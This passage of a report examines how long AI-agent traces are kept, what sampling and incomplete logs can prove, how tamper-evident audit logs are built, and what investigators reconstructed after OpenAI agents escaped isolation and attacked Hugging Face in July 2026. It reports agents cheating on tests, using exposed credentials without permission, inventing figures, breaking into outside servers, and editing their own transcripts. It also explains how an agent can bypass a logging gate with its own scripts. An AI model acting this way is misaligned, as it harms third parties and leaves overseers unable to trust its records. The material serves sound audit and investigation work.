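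A 54-day-old record would have expired under the default settings of Splunk, LangSmith, Datadog, X-Ray and Google Cloud Trace. Application Insights would have kept it for another 36 days. OpenAI evidently keeps at least some records much longer, because The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. A laboratory has its own reasons to keep transcripts of training and evaluation runs, but a shop or bank that uses an agent through a tracing service may have nothing comparable.

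Each organisation that holds records has its own discovery delay. Services Australia learned of the breach on 11 September, when staff checked the inbox that had received OpenAI's email the day before, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. If the agency kept the portal's logs for 90 days, the entries about the breach would have expired on 17 September. A retention period therefore has to cover both the delay before a warning arrives and the time the organisation needs to act on it.

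The delay in Anthropic's case is less certain. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach was then between three and four months old. Discovery took at most that long, since Anthropic may have known for some time before the announcement. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face. If the same search uncovered the April breaches, their transcripts had lasted for about three months, far longer than most tracing services keep data by default.

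A company can take longer to disclose an incident than it took to discover it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in mid-September. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it failed to find. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, more than three months before telling the public.

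Sometimes an outsider holds the record that matters. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. Somebody had deleted the pages, but outside researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. They didn't need access to OpenAI's records or depend on how long OpenAI kept them. An edit history can prove that the posts existed, but only OpenAI's records would show which run wrote each one and on what instruction.

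We can't estimate the average delay from these cases, because there are few of them, they come from two companies that went looking, and they exclude harms that nobody has discovered. They do show that delays of around two months happen even at companies with unusually good records and strong reasons to search them. The 30-day mean may well be too short for an ordinary company that waits for complaints.

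Records are also more likely to still exist if companies look sooner. KBC reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use, and that this let it alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. At that speed, even Splunk's 8 days would be enough. But monitoring shortens the delay only for harms it detects, so retention still matters for the others.

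### Searches that failed at Alibaba

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mint*, studied trace queries at Alibaba, where tracing covered more than 20,000 services on over a million machines and combined head sampling with tail sampling. Over 30 days, an average of 27.17 per cent of the traces that analysts asked for were missing because the samplers had not kept them. Their study appears to be the industrial research that Wu and colleagues cite.

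In one case, analysts on 25 March 2024 needed particular requests from 21 March. Nobody could have written a sampling rule to keep those requests, because the reason for wanting them arose only later. Someone investigating a harmful agent run has the same problem, usually after a much longer delay.

But the 73 per cent hit rate is not an investigator's chance of finding the right trace. Alibaba's analysts were maintaining software, and tail sampling favours the slow and faulty requests that such analysts want, not successful exports. If the company stored only a small share of its traces, a hit rate that high means that the sampling rules were fairly good at selecting the traces that analysts would later want. The study also counted only traces lost to sampling, not records that had expired. And it measured queries rather than harms. Analysts who know that most traces are missing may stop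 searching, and nobody searches for the trace of a harm that has gone unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues respond with a system, also called Mint, that separates what many traces have in common, such as the sequence of services they passed through, from what varies, such as the values in a database query. Mint stores the common pattern for every trace but the variable values for only a selection. An investigator who looked up the invented export could then expect to learn that the run followed a pattern that included an export. As with Gleaner, though, she might not be able to tell whether the run exported the customer table or a public price list if Mint had treated the table's name as a variable.

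### What a sample can show

Sampled traces are good evidence of how often something happens. Ertl (2021) sets out the mathematics in *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*. The basic method weights each stored trace by the inverse of its chance of being stored. If a company keeps every run that uses the export tool and 1 per cent of the others, each stored export run counts as one and each other stored run counts as a hundred. The resulting total is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the company repeated the sampling many times.

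Weighting the stored traces to estimate what was dropped works only if every run has some chance of being stored and the company knows that chance. Ertl excludes sampling rates of zero because no weight can make up for something the tool never keeps. If a rule drops all traces with a certain attribute, the analyst therefore can't estimate them from the remaining traces.

For N runs of a given kind, each stored independently with probability p, the estimated total has a standard deviation of √(N × (1/p − 1)). Say the invented company made 3 million runs in 30 days, of which 100,000 sent an email to an outside address. A 1 per cent sample would put that number at 100,000, give or take about 3,100, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. If just one run exported the customer table, the same method would estimate zero 99 times out of 100 and 100 the other time. Neither estimate matches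 the true count of one, although the method is unbiased because its estimates average to one.

A sample can also put an upper limit on how common an unseen harm might be. Suppose the company stored a random 30,000 of its 3 million runs, and reviewers read all of the stored runs and found none harmful. If the true rate of harmful runs were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^30,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 1 in 10,000, so this is the upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence. Up to about 300 of the 3 million runs could therefore have been harmful.

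At a sampling rate of 1 per cent, the limit is about 300 harmful runs whether the company makes 1 million runs or 10 million. More runs lower the limit on the rate of harm, but that rate then applies to more runs. To lower the limit on the number of harmful runs, the company has to store a larger share of its runs. At 10 per cent, the limit is about 28. These limits assume that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise only half, the limit at 1 per cent doubles to about 600.

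A figure of 1 in 10,000 may be useful to a regulator who wants to know whether harmful exports are rare. It doesn't help a customer whose details have leaked, because her case could be one of the 300. Ertl notes that with any method of sampling "there is no guarantee that the traces of interest were recorded".

### What an empty search proves

Suppose the investigator thinks it 50 per cent likely that one of the company's agents exported the table, and that otherwise an outside intruder did. She searches the stored traces and finds no such export. How much this should change her mind depends on s, the chance that the search would have found the run if an agent had exported the table. This chance is the survival probability multiplied by the chance that the search recognises a surviving run from its record. If the search never produces a false match when the agents are innocent, then by Bayes'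 rule the empty search multiplies the odds that an agent did it by 1 − s.

If the company kept a random 1 per cent of its traces and none had expired, the odds go from 1 to 0.99, and her suspicion falls from 50 to 49.7 per cent. If it kept 99 per cent, the odds fall to 0.01 and her suspicion to 1 per cent. The table gives results for other values, including for an investigator who starts out 90 per cent sure.

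| Chance that the search would have found the run (s) | Suspicion after an empty search, from 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 89.9% |
| 37% | 39% | 85% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Once she knows when the export took place, she should use the actual delay, not the average. In the invented case that makes s zero, so she learns nothing from the empty search. A report stating only that "a search of the agent traces found no unauthorised export" would be true, but most readers would misunderstand it.

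An investigator who finds the complete trace of a run and sees no export in it can clear that run, whatever the sampling rate. An empty search doesn't clear a run, because the run may not have been sampled. With a small sample, she will rarely have the trace she needs. If 200 runs used the database credential in the hour of the export, a 1 per cent sample would contain two of them on average. She could clear those two if their traces were complete and showed no export, but 198 would remain, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that the sample contains the run she is looking for. A company can therefore learn a good deal about its agents in general from such a sample, but can rarely use it to clear or identify any one of them.

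Some samplers keep only parts of a trace. In the method that Ertl studies, each span can have its own sampling rate, and the sampler uses one random number for the whole trace to choose which spans to keep. A company that stored every tool call but only 1 per cent of model calls would have complete traces for only 1 per cent of the runs that contain both. With arbitrary rates, an analyst often can't tell whether spans are missing. If a partial trace shows no export, the run may still have included one, unless she knows that the sampler kept every span of that kind.

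The companies' statements to Australia are also reports of empty searches, and they differ in strength. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records. It had already identified the run and could describe in some detail what the agent did, such as creating a small test file on the server and reading it back. If OpenAI has the full transcript with every tool result, and no patient records appear in it, that is strong evidence that the agent did not access any during that run. Kwon's statement that OpenAI knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites was weaker, because the company was still working through about 50 petabytes of data and he said it might find more.

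Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry: "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked". A search of hundreds of millions of transcripts is very large, but its size alone doesn't determine how likely it was to find a breach if one had happened. If Anthropic kept all the relevant transcripts and its search recognises 80 per cent of breaches, finding nothing would reduce a 50 per cent suspicion to about 17 per cent. If it kept only half of them, the suspicion would fall to about 38 per cent. To judge such a statement, an outsider would need to know what share of the transcripts the company had kept, how far back they went, and how many known breaches the search method finds in tests.

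## What must an audit record contain, and why do complete logs still have gaps?

If the company in the invented case had recorded everything its agents did and kept it for years, neither sampling nor deletion would have hidden the customer export. The investigator could search the log and trust an empty result, provided the entries held the facts she needed, nobody had altered them, and no agent could export a table without leaving an entry. Careful design and standard cryptography can largely deal with missing facts and altered entries. Actions that never reached the log are harder to deal with, because nothing in the log shows that they are missing.

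### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues derive five conditions from what an auditor must establish to reach a verdict: what the agent did (action recoverability), in what circumstances (lifecycle coverage), whether this complied with a stated policy (policy checkability), who or what was responsible (responsibility attribution), and how far anyone can trust the evidence (evidence integrity).

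Action recoverability combines coverage and fidelity. An action is covered if at least one field about it survives, and fidelity is the average share of needed fields that survive, counting only covered actions. Suppose an auditor needs five fields for each of ten actions: the tool, its arguments, the result, the time and the caller. The log has full entries for four actions, only the tool and the time for another four, and nothing for the last two. Coverage is then 80 per cent, and fidelity is 70 per cent (the average of four entries at 100 per cent and four at 40). Multiplying the two gives 56 per cent, so the auditor has 28 of the 50 facts she needs. Neither measure reflects which facts matter most, even though losing the recipient of one email may damage an inquiry more than losing the times of all the other actions.

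Lifecycle coverage concerns the stages of a run, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In one of the paper's examples, a log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those stages, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the check. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of stages in the record and the total length of the missing ones, since a log that lacks one stage in ten might lack a single step or a thousand. If a log has no approval stage, either nobody approved the action or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each stage so that auditors can tell which happened.

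The main measure of how well a record attributes responsibility is the share of actions for which it preserves every link from the program that acted back to the person who requested the action. A trace identifier helps join these links but doesn't prove who acted, because any program that handles the identifier can copy it.

Evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash-chained log links its entries so that changing one breaks the links after it. At the highest, a signed log lets outsiders check entries without relying on the system that wrote them. The other four conditions depend on integrity, since an auditor gains little from a detailed record that somebody may have rewritten.

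*Auditable Agents* is a position paper whose evidence comes from separate studies that used the researchers' own tools. The researchers scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, which are only indirect evidence of poor audit records. They also measured the overhead of checking tool calls as they happen, and tested whether an auditor could work out from text alone which agent had written it. They did not fully audit any deployed system or say how much coverage or fidelity is enough, so the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a tested standard.

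### How one missing field can defeat a policy check

An auditor who compares a record with a policy may find that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record cannot settle the question. In the third case, the policy is undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a field the policy requires is missing from every recorded step that could help decide it, however many other events the log contains. The proof follows almost directly from their definition, under which a policy is decidable only if those steps together supply every required field.

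Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each external email before the agent sends it. To check this, an auditor needs the recipient, the time of sending, the approval and the time of the approval. If the log links each of 10,000 external emails to an approval but has no field for the approval time, the auditor can't show that any of them complied, because staff may have clicked "approve" after the email was sent. The auditor could have checked this if the format had included that field, but logging more emails without it wouldn't help.

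The definition is stricter than necessary for finding some violations. If the approval log is complete and contains no approval for an email, an auditor can identify a violation without knowing the time of any approval. But she needs that time to show that an email complied.

Official formats can leave out fields that matter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only these fields could be useless for checking a rule about who may receive what. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

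It also matters who writes the approval entry. In Zhao's worked example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires each approval to be recorded on a separate authorisation server, with the recipient's name and a hash of the attachment (a short code, computed from the file, that changes if the file does). For one email, the agent's own chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's name, but the server's log is complete and contains no such approval, so the email violated the policy. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration. The auditor can't conclude that this email violated the policy, because the lost log may have contained the approval.

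### Building a log that shows deletions

A company can build such a log by passing every tool call through a gate. The gate writes an entry with the tool, the arguments, the caller and the policy decision before it lets the call proceed, then adds another entry with the result. If the machine crashes after an email has gone out but before the gate records the result, the log still shows that the agent was about to send it, and an investigator can check the mail server to find out what happened. If the gate wrote its only entry after the action, the same crash would leave no entry for the email.

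The gate numbers the entries in sequence and chains them by computing a hash of each entry's content together with its number and the previous entry's hash. It can also add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The table shows a log of three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Number | Action | Previous hash | Own hash |
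|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the customer database | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Export the customer table | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Send an email to the clerk | 7be2 | d95f |

If an intruder deletes entry 2, the numbers jump from 1 to 3, and entry 3 refers to the hash 7be2, which no longer belongs to any entry. The log in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed authorisation system for agents, is built this way, and its checking program distinguishes gaps in the numbering from broken links and altered entries.

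A more careful intruder would renumber entry 3 as entry 2, link it to a41c and compute a new hash. Anyone can compute a hash, so the shorter log would pass the check. A signature prevents this as long as the intruder doesn't have the key. The company does have the key, so it can rewrite its own log, and the rewrite will show only if somebody outside its control kept a copy of the old hash, d95f.

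Deleting the last entry is easier still. Entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain with valid signatures. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that a chain cut short this way looks like a log that had fewer entries to begin with. An auditor therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

| What happened to the log | Chain and numbering alone | With signatures and a safe key | With the latest hash and count held outside |
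|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted entry 2 and left entry 3 alone | Shows | Shows | Shows |
| Someone deleted entry 2 and rebuilt entry 3 | Does not show | Shows | Shows |
| Someone deleted entry 3 | Does not show | Does not show | Shows |
| The software never wrote the export | Does not show | Does not show | Does not show |

In the last row, we assume the export bypassed the gate. The email becomes entry 2 and links correctly to entry 1, so the chain shows no gap. An outside copy of the latest hash can't reveal the missing export either, because it is a hash of the same incomplete log.

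Many current agents lack even basic protection for their logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most use a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao gives a short proof that signing cannot solve this. Suppose that in one possible history of a month, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third email without approval, and that email is missing from its log. The agent's log and signatures are identical in both histories. Any check based only on this log must therefore give the same verdict in both, and a verdict of "complied" would be wrong in the second. So the agent's log alone can never prove that every email had approval.

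A company needs much better records to show that its agents behaved well than a critic needs to show a single violation. If the company claims that its agents sent only approved emails, one authentic email with no matching entry in a complete approval log disproves the claim, even if other records are missing.

To prove completeness, an auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators don't write. In Zhao's example, every external email must pass through the firm's mail gateway. The gateway lists four emails with attachments, but the agent's signed and verified log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record could have settled this if it had also included which program sent each email. The auditor should also check each log entry against the gateway's record,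 since an entry with no matching email may be false.

Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A hash-chained log that the agent's surrounding software kept about itself exposed none, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The experiment was small, but its results are consistent with the proof.

Not every action has such a second record. Emails, payments and database queries reach systems that can keep their own logs. But if an agent reads a file on its own machine and passes the contents to another agent on the same machine, there may be no independent system to record either step.

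### When the log stops working

Even a gate that covers every tool call needs a rule for what to do when it can't write an entry. It can fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which lets the action go ahead without a record.

Suppose the company's 100,000 daily runs each include two actions that it wants to log, and the log is unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the actions are spread evenly, a gate that fails closed would block about 6,000 of them a month, and one that fails open would let about 6,000 happen unrecorded. The unrecorded actions would all fall within those 43 minutes, so they would not be a random sample, and an intruder who can overload the log can choose which minutes those are. If the gate fails closed, the same intruder can stop the company's agents from working.

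A company can reduce this conflict by having the gate write to a disk on its own machine and send copies elsewhere in the background. The action then waits only for the local disk. But until an entry has been copied, an intruder who controls the machine can destroy it. The company could also let harmless searches continue when the gate can't record them, and block only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, exports and external emails.

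Checking and recording each call need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a gate that members of their group built. Aegis extracts the text from each tool call's arguments, looks for signs of risk, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It keeps signed and hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. At the median, it would add less than half a second to a run with 50 tool calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

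The measurement covers extracting the text, a round trip to the checking service, classification and the policy decision. The paper does not report how long Aegis takes to confirm that an entry has reached permanent storage or a second machine. A gate that waited for this confirmation before every action could well be slower. Blocking can also interrupt harmless work. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. A company could avoid those false alarms by using the gate only to record.

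### Two designs for an audit trail

An "audit trail for AI" can record quite different things. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for a record of a model's history and the decisions people made about it. This trail covers the choice of a base model, the data used to adapt it, its test results, the settings in use after release, and later incidents. It also includes approvals, temporary exemptions from normal rules, and formal statements about matters such as data licences, each with the person responsible and the reasons.

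In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use, what instructions it had, and who had approved its release. This information is often scattered across emails, configuration files and engineering tools. The proposed audit trail would bring it together, but the bank would still have to read the conversation to find out why the customer received that advice.

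Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library that records training events, data registrations and human approvals in a hash-chained file. For each request to a deployed model, it can also store the time taken and hashes of the request and response. They show how to add the library to existing software but report no measurements of speed, storage or success in real investigations. They write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. But as the three-entry example shows, the auditor needs an outside copy of the latest hash and entry count to detect a deleted ending in a simple chain.

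The other design records individual actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each event eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. These fields would give an investigator most of what she needs to know about the clerk's email. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because logging it raises privacy concerns and some model providers may forbid it.

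Their recorder chains the events and groups them into batches of, for example, 100. It computes one hash for each batch in a way that lets an auditor check whether an event belongs to the batch without seeing the others. It then combines this hash with the hash of the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The blockchain is meant for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite.

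Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on simulated agent activity. With every protection on, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch took longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Unlike the Aegis figures, these include no policy check or network trip, so they don't show which system is faster. On five real runs of a coding agent, with only 38 events in total, the recorder again added only microseconds at the median.

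They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. A chain misses only changes to the final event, so this 90 per cent rate reflects the positions they chose. Adding the batch hashes revealed every edit and deletion. Detecting that someone had kept two conflicting versions of the log required the published hashes, because each version was consistent on its own.

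The structured fields also helped with searching. When the researchers looked for one policy check in a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log returned 79 results, only one of them correct. A search of the structured records returned just the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions, so searching could be harder in a real investigation.

Neither design guarantees that every action reaches the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent bypasses the recorder, they cannot detect the omission from the log alone. Their system also lets actions continue without the blockchain's protection when the blockchain is unavailable. The two designs would work well together, since one could show who approved the bank's chatbot and the other could show what an agent did on a given afternoon.

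### How real systems lose events

An agent that can run its own programs can often bypass a gate on its tools. Instead of calling the email tool, it can write a short script that sends the message. The gate records that the agent ran a script, perhaps with the script's text, but not that an email went out. In a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, Nian and colleagues found an add-on with a command that downloads code from the internet and runs it immediately. A log of the agent's commands would contain the download command but not what the downloaded code did. The most direct remedy is to block the agent's other routes to the outside world, so that its emails must go through the gateway and its database queries through a server that keeps its own log. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the gate on special hardware that can prove to outsiders which version of the software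 is running, though they have not built this.

#### Full queues

An entry can also disappear between the program that writes it and the place that stores it. Programs usually put entries in a queue and send them in groups, and when the queue fills up, entries can be dropped. The overloaded services in Zhang and colleagues' tail-sampling test dropped spans for this reason.

Microsoft had a similar problem with ordinary security logs in September 2024. For about two and a half weeks, a bug stopped some of the programs that collect logs for its cloud services from uploading them. The programs kept saving entries to local storage, but if the storage filled up before someone restarted the program, new entries overwrote the oldest ones. This left permanent gaps in some customers' security logs, including their records of who had signed in. Microsoft had introduced the bug while fixing another problem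 in its log collection.

Sequence numbers reveal such losses if the source assigns them before entries join the queue. If entry 5,000 arrives and the next one is number 7,201, the storage system can report that 2,200 entries are missing. It can't detect a loss when entries stop arriving, because an idle agent looks the same as a broken connection. A regular message with the latest entry number, sent even when nothing has happened, would distinguish the two.

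OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.4.0*, which defines a protocol for sending trace data, recommends that a sender record any failure to deliver data. This record gives an investigator at least the approximate time of a gap. But a successful reply means only that the next server accepted the data. That server may be an intermediate collector, which can still lose the data before it reaches storage.

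#### Text that is off by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents make the chat history optional. For model calls, its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* likewise permit tools to capture what users send to a model but do not require it. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes the current event for storing inputs, outputs and chat history as "explicitly Opt-In" and notes that it isn't yet available in every programming language.

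Privacy is one good reason for this default. Another is that prompts can be long enough to slow an application or exceed what a tracing tool can handle. But turning the setting on after a complaint doesn't recover the text of earlier runs.

Format changes can also hide records. According to OpenTelemetry, existing tools should keep using their older version of the conventions unless the operator opts into the new one. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and an investigator who searches for only one name could miss the records that use the other.

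#### Events that cost extra

Sometimes the provider records an event but supplies it only to customers who pay more. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used forged credentials to read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online service at more than twenty organisations. The US State Department discovered the intrusion because its logs included an event that Microsoft records when someone opens a message. At the time, only a more expensive subscription included this event. A customer on the standard plan could have kept and searched every log entry it received without finding any sign that someone had read its email.

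In July 2023, after criticism, Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers more detailed logs, including records of email access, and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. Companies that rent agents could also have gaps in their logs, because the provider may give them only the entries their contract covers. They need to check which types of event the provider withholds and whether it samples the rest.

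#### Attempts to make OpenTelemetry suitable for audits

Some OpenTelemetry contributors have tried to add the stronger guarantees that auditors need. The contributor mlenkeit (2024) proposed a working group on audit logging, which was then outside the project's scope. One reviewer asked for a prototype of the collector with a "higher guarantee on data delivery", including completeness and integrity. In 2025, ApeiroRA's *Audit Log Proof of Concept for OpenTelemetry* attempted to work out the requirements and possible solutions. That October, MJarmo (2025) offered experimental Go software in *POC for go auditlog sdk*. It saves audit entries to an append-only file before processing them.

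Guidance from the same effort recommends putting reliable storage ahead of speed and accepting duplicate entries rather than risking missing ones. This suits an audit record because an investigator can remove duplicates if each entry has its own identifier. However, these are proposals and prototypes, so the standard tracing software may not guarantee delivery. Even guaranteed delivery would cover only entries that a program had created, so an email sent by an unmonitored script would still be missing.

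## What could investigators reconstruct after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had kept full transcripts of the agents' runs, and outside researchers later measured how much of the activity those transcripts captured. The case is therefore a test of how much investigators can reconstruct when almost no records have been lost to sampling or deletion.

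From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they began using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they could all reach, as a message board, and some found a way through it to the internet. They found login credentials for Hugging Face that were publicly exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

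### What the investigators had

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that studies what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The board had 1.2 million entries, but most were encoded fragments of files, and a single file could take up thousands of entries. Reassembled, the entries made over 70,000 messages and files.

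OpenAI found most of the transcripts through a text search for the board's location in ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July, which returned 1,196 runs. As with the Alibaba queries, nobody could have written a sampling rule based on that location in advance, because the agents chose it only on 8 July.

With these records, the researchers could attribute actions to particular agents and follow the attack from one agent to the next. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the board by asking for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task found the board, received the founder's research and began to hand out work. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c posted working credentials for Hugging Face, and early the next morning it got the company's servers to disclose data. That afternoon, another agent, JAN183411, gained the ability to run its own commands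 on them. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work from the second agent, directly or through others. The investigators also knew that the agents had originally been instructed to use only the intended flaw.

The transcripts also provided evidence about motives, but didn't settle the question. Hugging Face, without access to the agents' reasoning, inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read that reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI's technical report on the incident still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

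### How complete were the transcripts?

The researchers couldn't tell from the transcripts alone which ones were missing, so they used the message board as a second record. They randomly sampled 100 messages written between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. For each message, they had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that created it.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
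| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

A more detailed table in the same appendix splits the six messages in the middle row into groups that add up to seven, so one of its counts must be wrong, but the error is too small to affect the result. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 per cent of it. The second figure is lower because an agent's transcript can be in the set but lack the part where the agent wrote a message.

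With a sample of 100 messages, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 95 to almost 100 per cent for the share whose author was in the set, and about 86 to 97 per cent for the share with a recorded action. "Well over 95 per cent" is therefore a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone supports. A separate estimate that 3 to 4 per cent of activity was lost to technical resets is consistent with the share with a recorded action.

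The same method had already shown that an earlier set of records was much less complete. On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then checked about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. After this, OpenAI collected the larger set and invited the researchers back. Without the check, they might have published an account based on less than a third of the activity, with no way of knowing how much they had missed.

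The check measures how well the transcripts cover messages, but an agent could have attacked Hugging Face without writing any. OpenAI's search also selected runs that mentioned the board, so it would have missed an attacker that never used the board. A more direct test would draw a random sample of the actions that Hugging Face recovered and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

The board was not a complete record of the agents' messages either. Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory, through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages within Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not examine it closely, and their searches suggested that the channels outside Artifactory carried only a small minority of the traffic. Some agents tried to delete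 or edit messages on the board. The researchers saw no attempt succeed, but the sample could not have included any message deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it.

### What the transcripts lacked

Each agent ran its commands in a container, an isolated computing environment that was occasionally reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the most recent part of the transcript and of the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. In one transcript, an agent reasoned about messages that it had evidently sent but could not remember. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from this agent.

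Other transcripts seem to have been cut short. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board half an hour, two hours and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. The last came from a program that the agent had left running in the background, so that transcript may be complete. But an investigator with only that transcript would not have known that the program was still sending messages hours later.

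The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each run, so they held less timing information than an ordinary debugging trace. To estimate the missing times, the researchers searched for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example in a web server's reply, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. They tested the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test over-represents stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

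Agents also altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler changes and expect the true share to be somewhat higher. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two reports are hard to reconcile unless they cover different logs or mean different things by an affected log. The difference matters for an audit because a hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was recorded.

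The researchers had nearly all the transcripts but still couldn't answer some questions. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the researchers had identified. The researchers don't know why. The cause may lie in the systems that ran the agents, which the transcripts might not show because they record only what reached each agent.

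### What Hugging Face could see

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it could already describe how the attacker had got in and moved through its systems. It had recorded more than 17,000 events and used AI agents to analyse them within hours. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it was or whose.

Hugging Face published the fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a count of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. The count starts two days before the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers, so it includes preparations elsewhere. Most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account in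 Fortune (2026).

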